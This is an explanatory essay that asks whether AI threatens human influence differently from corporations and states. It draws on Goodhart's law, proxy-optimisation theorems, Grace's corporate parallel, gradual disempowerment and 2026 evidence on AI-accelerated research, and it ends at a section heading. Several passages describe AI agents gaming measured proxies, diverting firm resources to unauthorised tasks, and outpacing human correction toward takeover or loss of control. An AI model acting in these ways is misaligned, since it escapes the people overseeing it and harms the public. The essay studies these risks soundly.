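# Do AI systems threaten human influence in a different way from corporations and states?

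## What is being compared: measured targets, institutions and loss of human influence

People use corporations, states and artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do things that individuals cannot do alone, or cannot do as well. In each case somebody has to decide what counts as success, and they usually choose a number: profit for a corporation, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces) for a state, and a score or reward for an AI system. Any of the three can raise its number while the people around it end up worse off.

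Writers on AI risk disagree about how much this likeness proves. Some conclude that an AI system with a narrow objective poses the same kind of danger that firms and states already do. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has restated the usual argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI. Others reply that firms and states are limited because they consist of people and need people, and that machines would remove both limits. The central question is what AI adds if firms and states already pursue measurable targets at people's expense.

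The debate contains two separate complaints. One is that a powerful organisation may serve people badly because it pursues the wrong measured target. The other is that people may lose the power to do anything about it. The first can happen without the second. For example, a bank that cheats its customers harms them, but they can still sue, complain or take their money elsewhere.

### Proxies and proxy failure

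A proxy is a measurable quantity, such as profit or GDP, that someone pursues in place of the goal it stands for. Proxy failure occurs when pursuing the proxy undermines the real goal. The older name for this is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original formulation, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

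John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that a single mechanism produces such failures in institutions, brains and machines. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague offered a reward for every dead rat. Deliveries soared, but the number of rats underground seemed not to change. As the corpses piled up, the officials switched to paying one cent per tail. Residents brought in thousands. Rats without tails began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for their tails. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

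The mechanism starts with a party that has a goal. John and colleagues call this party the regulator, a term that also covers a market or a brain circuit. Economists call it the principal when it is a person or body that sets a task for someone or something else. The officials in Hanoi needed something they could count, because they could not keep a running census of rats, and even a perfect census would not have told them which resident to pay. Nearly every principal needs such a measure, for two further reasons. Nobody can foresee everything that will follow from rewarding a given act, and anyone who wants to choose consistently between options needs a scale to rank them on.

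Pressure towards failure then arises only when whoever scores well on the proxy gains by it and the system is complex enough for the proxy to rise for reasons unconnected with the goal. Killing wild rats raised the count of tails and lowered the number of rats. Farming rats also raised the count, and did so more efficiently. Once tails earned money, people shifted their effort from hunting to farming.

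Nobody in this sequence has to intend harm, or even know what the goal is. Addictive drugs act on dopamine, a chemical signal the brain uses as a rough measure of value, and so strengthen drug-seeking at the expense of health. An AI system can arrive at a high-scoring but useless behaviour by trial and error. John and colleagues list about two dozen cases of the same pattern, including body counts as a proxy for victory in Vietnam, clicks as a proxy for entertainment, and profit and GDP as proxies for prosperity. They concede that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis about complexity and that they have no formal model of the common mechanism. Their survey supports an analogy between firms and AI systems, but it does not establish whether the failures are equally severe.

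In a reply to critics, they distinguish two ways a proxy can fail. In "open" failure, the proxy was poor to begin with. GDP, for example, leaves out unpaid care at home whether or not any government targets GDP. In "closed" failure, targeting an adequate measure makes it worse, as in Hanoi. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because relying more heavily on the proxy may still help in an open case but tends to aggravate a closed one.

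Large organisations often set targets in layers, each a proxy for the one above. A firm's managers who want profit might reward the sales department for revenue, and the department might reward its staff for the number of telephone calls they make. Staff can then cut calls short to make more of them, and lose sales. John and colleagues point out that the market limits this waste, since a firm whose internal measures stray too far from profit goes bankrupt. They also mention a safeguard they think is unique to human settings: people care to some degree about the purpose of their work, and employees who do may notice when a measure is going wrong. But the market safeguard protects only profit, which is itself a proxy for what the public wants. A factory that saves money by polluting a river can stay in business for years while the pollution harms its neighbours.

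An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, can create the same sort of gap inside a firm. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that values both the firm's profit and a score from an unauthorised task, for which the owner would pay nothing. The score f(b) rises with the resources b that the agent diverts, but each extra unit adds less.

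### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how hard and how effectively a system pushes its proxy up. A small example separates it from the choice of proxy.

A firm has 100 staff hours to divide between sales work, s, and honest service, h. It measures only s, which is its proxy for the true value of its work, √s + √h. Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either activity adds less value than the hour before, so the firm does best with plenty of both.

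| Hours on sales (the proxy) | Hours on honest service | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

A firm that starts with ten hours on sales gains by pursuing its proxy until it reaches an even split, where the value is 14.1. A mild push past that point, to 80 and 20, reduces the value to 13.4, and full optimisation reduces it to 10. The losses also get steeper: moving thirty hours from service to sales, from the even split to 80 and 20, lowers the value by about 0.7, while moving the very last hour lowers it by about 0.95. The proxy is the same in every row of the table, and only the pressure differs. A manager who checks the sales figures once a year uses the same flawed measure as one who moves every remaining hour out of service, but the results are very different.

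Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L numbers, x₁ to x_L, one for each attribute that people value. True value U(x) and a cost function C(x) both rise with every attribute. Only worlds with C(x) ≤ 0 are possible, which represents shared and limited resources. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ below which it cannot fall. A designer gives a machine a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state x*, then every omitted attribute k is at its floor, so x*ₖ = bₖ.

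To prove this, suppose that some omitted attribute were still above its floor at the final state. The machine could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. In the 100-hour firm, the same reallocation removes the last hour of service.

Their own example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about four attributes. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are hard to measure, and the community's well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. True value rises at first, levels off and then drops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and value eventually fell below its starting level each time.

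However, a world with its omitted attributes at their floors is not always worse than the world before optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad, and if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the first assumption is too weak, because it does not by itself guarantee a loss where the floors are high. He also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth offers a simpler condition. If some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's, then full optimisation must make the world worse.

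The 100-hour firm meets Neth's condition whenever its staff use all their hours and give some to each activity. The square of its true value is then 100 + 2√(sh), which is more than 100 when s and h are both above zero, so the true value starts above the 10 that remains at the end. If staff instead spend 16 hours on each activity and leave 68 unused, the true value is 8, and even full optimisation of sales would raise it to 10. Crude targets can therefore improve a badly run organisation.

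Neth stresses that these are long-run results and give no rate of decline. The rate matters when people can intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a designer who can replace the proxy, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals of length δ. If the world changes at a rate below ε, it moves less than εδ between checks. As long as that distance stays within the region where the proxy and true value still rise together, the designer can increase true value in every interval. The guarantee can fail if the machine changes the world faster or the designer checks less often. The result also assumes that the machine wastes no resources and that the designer knows which attributes matter most at each moment. Neth doubts that designers could know this, since people who could measure everything they value would have little reason to use proxies.

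In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take the argument to its extreme. They consider a machine that knows its environment and chooses whatever course of action scores highest on a fixed objective that rewards outcomes. Under the conditions they set, random or simple behaviour is safe and great competence leads to catastrophe. For example, a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid would need skill to do serious damage. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted, and might cause a few minor problems. A designer could avoid catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want, or by limiting the machine's capability. The right limit produces good results as well as safe ones. No firm, state or present AI system maximises a fixed objective with full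 knowledge of its surroundings, so the theorem describes a limiting case.

Employers reached a milder version of the same advice long ago. John and colleagues review economic models of pay, which repeatedly show that an employer should reward a measure less strongly when people can distort it. This helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages instead of paying by results.

Several writers expect AI to increase the optimisation pressure on measured targets. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart's law matters more when more power goes into optimising the proxy, and that AI increases this power. Neth adds that developers train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure, and that a single system may operate across the whole planet, whereas one person with a bad measure has a limited effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence, describes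 agents that push measurable output so hard that they erode unmeasured value as a by-product. Because checking the work is expensive, the people in charge see output rise and miss the damage.

### Disempowerment

Disempowerment is people's loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of it. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, while AI systems control a growing share of resources and economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, even though the economy looks rich, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

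Relative disempowerment would be hard to detect from the usual figures, because GDP and household income can both grow while it happens. A government that used either as its proxy for human welfare would conclude that it was succeeding.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. Explicit alignment is deliberate steering, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from an institution's need for people's work, taxes, custom or obedience. They connect disempowerment to proxies. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did, and people have less leverage to object once the institution no longer needs them. This could happen without a sudden takeover or a machine that seeks power. The argument is a forecast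 from incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet seen a society that could do without human labour and thought.

### From Hobbes's artificial man to AI

People compared institutions to machines long before the computer existed. Thomas Hobbes began *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of sovereign power, by likening a living body to clockwork, with a spring for a heart and wheels for joints. He then described the state as an artificial man, which people build for their own protection and which is bigger and stronger than a natural man.

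In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) builds on this image to argue that modern states and corporations are artificial agents with superhuman powers. He argues that they have more in common with smart machines than with the Roman Empire or other organisations of the distant past, mainly because people can copy them. The same blueprint works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea, more or less regardless of who staffs it. Runciman calls the rise of the modern state and corporation "the First Singularity", after the futurists' term for a coming moment when AI transforms human life. Over the past two centuries, the First Singularity brought rapid economic growth and more than doubled life expectancy, but it also brought global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

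Hobbes had a lower opinion of corporations than of states. *Leviathan 2.0*, a review of Runciman's book in Engelsberg Ideas, quotes Hobbes's description of corporations as lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, "like worms in the entrails of a natural man". Runciman expects states and corporations to compete for control of AI. The reviewer Blake Smith reads him as saying that these two older kinds of artificial agent will be the best means of restraining AI.

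Runciman qualifies the analogy, writing that states and corporations have so far not entirely escaped their human origins and make-up, and that thinking machines may change that. An institution designed to work with almost any staff still needs some staff. How far the analogy holds depends on what the human make-up of institutions has actually prevented.

### Five possible differences

An AI system, or an institution that runs on AI, might differ from the firms and states of the past in five ways.

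- Capability and speed: AI may push a proxy up more effectively than any organisation of people can, and faster than anyone can notice and respond.
- Unity of purpose: the departments and individuals inside a firm or state have aims of their own that pull against its official target, whereas many AI agents might all pursue the same one.
- Refusal: a member of an institution can decline, delay or expose an order that an AI system might simply carry out.
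- Dependence: a firm or state needs particular people in order to function, such as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and one that runs on AI might not.
- Outside correction: rivals, courts, parliaments or the public can force an institution to change course, and AI might weaken their power to do so.

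## The case for AI risk restated with corporations in place of AI

If corporations have stayed within bounds because they consist of people, an argument for AI risk should include that fact, and the usual argument does not. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) tested the usual argument by replacing AI systems with corporations and leaving the rest almost unchanged. "X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Most of the essay is about possible gaps in particular steps of the argument, but the corporate version, which comes last, is an objection to the whole argument.

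### Grace's parallel argument

Grace divides the usual case into three steps:

1. Any superhuman AI system that people build will probably be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes it wants will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it.

By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human being. An organisation can clear that bar on many tasks.

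People have an economic reason to build goal-directed machines, because they can give a machine an objective and leave the planning to it. According to "coherence arguments", a system with inconsistent preferences also has a reason to make them consistent. Both points apply to corporations. Investors buy shares in a company because they expect it to pursue a return, and a company whose divisions undo each other's work has a reason to reorganise. A third point, about how machine learning produces goals, does not apply to corporations, but Grace does not think the argument needs it.

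The argument that AI systems would have bad goals starts from the difficulty of specifying everything that people want. A system that pursues something else may compete with people for resources. Grace's example is an AI system whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in openly harmful ways. Her corporate version of the example is nearly the same, since a company can have that objective itself.

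Control of the future could then pass to such systems quickly or slowly. An AI system might destroy humanity with new technology, scheming or a cycle of self-improvement. It might also accumulate money and power over many years because it was more intelligent than the people around it. Large companies, too, have more expertise and money than almost any individual.

Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity. Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, and she describes a world much like the present one. In that world, large and powerful organisations pursue goals that differ from human goals but overlap with them enough that many people broadly favour the organisations' existence. These organisations seek power and cause trouble, which people and other organisations manage to contain.

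### What the objection can establish

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something false. Suppose someone argues that a particular dog will bite because it has teeth. Most dogs have teeth but never bite anyone, so having teeth is not enough to show that this dog will bite, although it still may. Such an objection shows that the reasoning is faulty, but it does not locate the fault or refute the conclusion.

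A defender of the AI argument could accept the parallel and predict that corporations will ruin humanity given enough time. Most would rather point to a difference. Grace anticipates three: corporations are not smart enough, they are not coherent enough, and they consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent. She replies that the AI argument must then refer to these differences, so that it applies "to one and not the other."

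If corporations are harmless because they are not smart enough, then outperforming the best human is not enough to make a system dangerous. Anyone arguing for AI risk must then explain how much more ability a dangerous system needs and why AI will reach that level. If corporations are too incoherent to take over, the person making the argument must show that AI systems will be more coherent than companies. Each such addition replaces a general argument with a claim about particular machines, which evidence can support or weaken. Grace regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

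### How a superintelligence would differ from a company

Defenders of the AI argument can meet her demand by listing properties that companies lack but that would belong to a superintelligence, an AI system with general abilities far beyond those of humans. The five that matter most for the comparison are strategic skill, serial speed, copying, self-improvement and unity of purpose.

Companies are far better than individuals at some kinds of thinking and barely better at others. A large manufacturer can design a much better passenger aircraft than its best engineer could alone, because separate teams can work on the wings, engines and electronics and then combine the results. The board game Go can't be divided up this way. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at Go than hire the strongest player available. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat a worldwide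 team that chose its moves over the internet.

A simple model explains why having more people improves a company's strategy so little. Suppose each person in a company proposes one plan. The quality of the plans follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the company always recognises and adopts the best plan.

| People proposing a plan | Average quality of the best plan |
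|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 139 |

The first tenfold increase in staff adds about 15 points, and the last adds about 6. The model also makes companies look better than they are, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers often miss the best idea. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of the moves that helped it win looked like a mistake to expert commentators. A company that asked a panel of professionals to judge each move would probably have rejected that one.

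Serial speed is the speed of work in which each step has to wait for the one before. Hiring more staff lets a company finish more work in a week, but it may not shorten the time a single decision takes. If five managers must approve a plan in turn and each takes a day, the plan takes five days however many other people the company employs. Delays like this are one reason governments can sometimes keep up with corporations. Software could do more work than a company and react sooner than any person in it.

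Expertise is also hard for companies to copy. A firm that wants more experts has to find, train and pay them, and the experts have to explain their thoughts to each other in speech and writing. The owner of one capable AI system can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and each copy starts with everything the original learned in training.

Companies have little scope to improve how they think, because they can rearrange their departments but cannot redesign their employees' brains. An AI system, by contrast, might help to rewrite its own methods of thinking. Companies neglect even modest aids to judgement. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

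Finally, the people in a company want things besides profit. An executive who could raise profits by breaking the law may hold back because the shareholders would take most of the gain while the executive would risk prison. Tobacco companies greatly harmed their customers, but their staff would surely have refused to carry out a plan to kill everyone, themselves included. A machine with a single objective would have no private interests to hold it back. Grace similarly argues that people with very bad values mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest, and she suspects that incentives would restrain a narrower range of values in more capable creatures.

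These differences are the kind Grace asks for, since they apply to a superintelligence and not to a company. But the superintelligence is hypothetical, and an actual AI system might have only some of them. They also don't answer another of her objections, that taking over the world is an extremely inefficient way to achieve almost any goal. She imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share more or less within the law. People buy enormous quantities of goods from Amazon, perhaps too many, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy. A defender of the case for AI risk therefore has to argue that AI would make a takeover both possible and efficient.

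### Governments as the better comparison

Governments may be a better comparison for AI than corporations. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also gained great power over their populations and caused mass deaths. Companies might have behaved the same way if governments had let them own nuclear weapons.

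This reply weakens Grace's objection, because an argument proves too much only if it also implies something false, and it is not obviously false that a government could destroy civilisation. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever, so the history of states contains no example of the permanent loss of control that the AI argument predicts.

The history of states also casts doubt on the proposed repair that relies on corporations having human members. States are made up of people too, and people built the weapons and carried out the killings. Human members are therefore not a sufficient safeguard on their own. They may still have prevented worse, but anyone who defends the argument on this basis has to show when human members prevent harm.

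### Whether companies or language models are agents at all

Both versions of the argument begin with goal-directed agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues deny that large models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are agents. They regard the agency of markets and states as a convenient fiction too, whereas Runciman calls states and corporations artificial agents.

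One view is that large models are like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price reduces many facts about production to one number, and GDP does something similar for a whole economy. A language model condenses a huge body of human writing and lets people rearrange it. On this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and people mistake the model for an agent because storytellers have always passed on information through invented characters.

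The idea that an institution pursues one goal is open to a similar doubt. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. No formula could determine how much of one aim its officials should give up for the other. Language models do not settle such conflicts, and they are not strictly maximisers either. An optimisation process adjusts a model's parameters during training, but the finished model does not search for the output with the highest score.

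If Farrell and colleagues are right, the arguments about AI and corporations both fail at their first step. Their account is persuasive about where a model's knowledge comes from, but less so about what developers can now do with models. They observed in March 2025 that even the newest reasoning models regularly began from a dialogue with a human user, but developers now run models as agents that pursue a set objective for days. They also accept that an artificial system could in principle have the capacities of an intelligent agent.

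An AI system becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding new ways to reach its objective, whether or not it has intentions. Grace describes a scale of goal-directedness that runs from a thermostat to a perfect maximiser. Near the thermostat are what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which push towards an outcome through fixed habits and never look for new ways to reach it. She thinks many useful AI systems could be of this kind and would pose little threat.

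### Copying and strategic skill in 2026

In September 2026 the AI developer OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The question was one of the most famous in mathematics and had been open for roughly 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Together they ran for 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, but no university could assemble a workforce of that size for just four days.

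Grace argued in 2022 that people overrate individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She concluded that a machine somewhat cleverer than a person would not match the achievements of a society unless it was on the scale of a society. The Navier–Stokes proof fits her view that large achievements come from many minds working together. It also makes that view less reassuring, because a developer can now create many of those minds by copying an AI system.

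The result depended on more than the number of agents. In the bell-curve model, the best of 10,000 ordinary ideas is still one that a single person could have had. But agents can build on each other's partial results, and mathematical ideas can be tested in a way that most strategies, such as a plan to win an election or enter a new market, cannot. OpenAI also published its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so nobody had to recognise a good idea on sight. People may have supplied some of the strategy too. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

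The proof therefore shows that AI systems can be copied cheaply and used in very large teams, and that they have exceeded human skill on at least one problem where a computer can check the answer. It does not show that they have the general strategic skill that defenders of the AI argument have in mind.

### Speed and self-improvement in 2026

The most detailed evidence on self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not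 explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that this figure may be lower because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

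Doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger change in the work of individual researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the old pace and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

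New methods require researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(LK). If K follows its previous trend, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

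She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring more people, no matter how many, because a team's useful output does not grow in proportion to its size. This is the same difference in serial speed, but within a company.

The figure of ten is an inference and depends on the model. Suppose instead that researchers used to spend half their time on code, AI agents multiply their code output by eight, and nothing else gets faster. The same kind of formula then gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8. Even that would be a large change for any research department, but neither number measures how quickly an AI system can act in the world, where it may have to wait for an experiment, a delivery or a signature.

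Grace wrote that feedback loops can run at very different speeds. Technology has long helped people improve technology, and she wanted evidence of a fast loop before she would accept a confident prediction of doom. METR's assessment is the kind of evidence she wanted, although it covers only one company over about a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but a single doubling is weak evidence for that forecast.

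AI systems can also improve fast while posing little present danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

There is no comparable evidence that AI systems have unity of purpose. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem co-operated on a task OpenAI set them, and their success does not imply that they shared any other aim. Two companies can use copies of the same model to negotiate against each other. Models can also behave less consistently the longer they reason, which is the opposite of how a system pursuing a single goal would behave.

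### Whether a firm acquires these properties from its agents

A company that uses AI agents acquires some of these properties immediately. It can buy a system that plays Go better than any employee could, or take on thousands of digital workers for a few days. OpenAI set its agents' task and published the result under its own name. This fits Grace's expectation that the proceeds of AI work will go to the systems' owners, since the systems may receive no wages and hold no property. In that case, AI initially adds to the power of companies and gives the machines little power of their own.

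Speed is harder to acquire, because it depends on who still has to approve a decision. In the earlier example, a plan needs five approvals of 24 hours each. If AI agents take over four of them and need one minute for each, the plan still takes just over a day, about five times as fast as before. If an agent replaces the last manager too, the plan takes five minutes, nearly 300 times faster again. A company that wants to move at the speed of its software therefore has a strong reason to remove the last person. That person may also be the executive who fears prosecution. The owners might still be liable for what the agents did, but nobody would have had the chance to stop it beforehand.

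Self-improvement is mainly available to the companies that develop AI. A retailer that rents AI agents has no control over the research and gets better agents only when the developer releases them. Mowshowitz quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models than they release and run them with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public can. The estimate is casual, but a developer could have a large advantage over its customers even if the true figure is much lower.

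The spread of these abilities could also help people keep control. Grace argues that an AI agent should be compared with a person using the best available AI tools, because people would not face it unaided. If courts, regulators and competitors also use such tools, an AI system with bad goals has a smaller lead over them, and any loss of control is slower and easier to prevent. Much depends on whether they adopt the tools in time. Farrell and colleagues observe that societies moderated the effects of earlier technologies with libel law, deposit insurance and securities regulation, which took sustained effort and repeated revision. If a company doubles its rate of progress, others have half as long to make the same adjustments.

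### The version of the argument that survives

Grace's objection defeats the claim that any goal-directed system with alien goals and more ability than a single human being will probably take control of the future. Corporations fit that description and have not taken control. A narrower argument survives. People are likely to lose control of a system if all of the following are true:

- It pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want, and it finds new ways to achieve that goal.
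- It acts, multiplies and improves faster than people and their institutions can correct it.
- It can carry on without the co-operation of people who have reasons of their own to hold back.

Some corporations have had harmful goals and pursued them inventively. But they have acted only as fast as their managers and relied on their staff, so the narrower argument does not imply that they will take over. The narrower argument also avoids Grace's point about the effort world domination would take, since people could lose control gradually without any system trying to seize it.

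The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns speed. Developers can copy AI systems cheaply, and AI probably accounts for most of a marked acceleration in research at one leading company. Neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor METR's assessment shows whether an AI system would have harmful goals of its own, but the surviving argument does not require such goals. A company that already pursues profit in ways that harm the public could meet all three conditions by handing its decisions and work to AI agents. That is close to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The outcome would then depend on how much institutions have so far been restrained by the people inside them and by their need for those people.

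## The claim that institutions serve people because they need them

Firms and states have always needed people to work for them, pay them and obey them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is the main reason institutions serve people as well as they do, and that AI could remove it. They reach their conclusion in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
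2. People keep these systems in line through explicit alignment, by steering them, and through implicit alignment, by being needed.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken.
4. AI may also pursue a system's existing bad incentives more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can spread. A company that grows rich can pay lobbyists, for example, and win laws that make it richer.
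6. If many systems drift away from human interests together, people could become disempowered and eventually lose even the means to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide. But those states still relied on people, who kept some influence over them, and states that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on how badly an institution can treat people and still survive.

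### Less need for people, and harder pursuit of bad targets

The argument contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that AI makes institutions less dependent on people, and that it makes them pursue their existing bad incentives harder.

Suppose a bank's AI system discovers a kind of fee that customers rarely notice, and the bank keeps all its staff. The bank needs people as much as before, but it has become better at making money at its customers' expense. Now suppose a town council replaces its clerks with software that applies the same rules in the same way. Residents get the same service, but if the council adopts a cruel rule next year, there will be no clerks to object. A regulator could ban the bank's fee, but that kind of remedy would not restore the clerks' influence.

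The claim about bad incentives is the older of the two. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He imagines someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. The persuader can try many messages and see which work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because trial and error cannot settle that question. Machine learning increases this difference in difficulty because it can test an enormous number of strategies against any goal that gives quick, measurable results.

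Christiano lists other pairs of this kind, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their effective control over resources. He expects machine learning to strengthen institutions' existing preference for measurable goals, and people's discussions about the future they want to have less and less effect on what happens.

He did not think this was the most likely future, and wrote in the comments on the original post that people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the same discussion that people could stay only partly in control for long. If they had fairly trustworthy AI, he argued, they would use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as the manipulation of users for clicks. If they could no longer undo such harms, they would go on to lose nearly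 all control. If he is right, the claim about bad incentives depends on the claim about dependence, because bad incentives do lasting harm only when people can no longer force a correction.

### Workers and customers

People steer the economy explicitly when they strike, boycott a company, choose an employer they approve of or give to a cause. Strikes and boycotts work only when a company needs what people are withholding. If a warehouse can run on robots, a strike by its staff costs the owner little. Explicit alignment therefore often depends on implicit alignment.

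Kulveit and colleagues illustrate implicit alignment with a cup of coffee. Farmers, scientists, lorry drivers and baristas all help to supply it, mostly out of self-interest. They don't have to care about the customer, because the customer can pay, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work.

In the United States, by their figures, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The percentages overlap because they divide the same total in two ways, by who earns it and by who spends it. The share going to pay now looks less stable. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the decline since 2000 came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI cannot be the main cause. Consumer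 spending has hardly changed, at about 68% of GDP.

A made-up economy shows how people could grow richer while losing influence. It produces 100 units a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. Households spend all their wages and a quarter of their income from capital, or 70 units in total. AI then doubles output and reduces the workers' share to 20%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
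|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 |
| Household spending | 70 | 80 |
| Household spending as a share of output | 70% | 40% |

Households buy more than before, but their choices now guide only 40% of production. The rest goes to whatever investors want to build, such as more data centres. Wages have also fallen by a third, a serious loss for anyone who owns no capital.

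Earlier machines did not have this effect, because displaced workers could move to tasks that machines could not do. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which sum to do and know what the answer means. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement too. They also expect competition to push companies to hand it over, since a firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that does not. And if people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which makes the switch more likely.

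### Taxpayers, officials and voters

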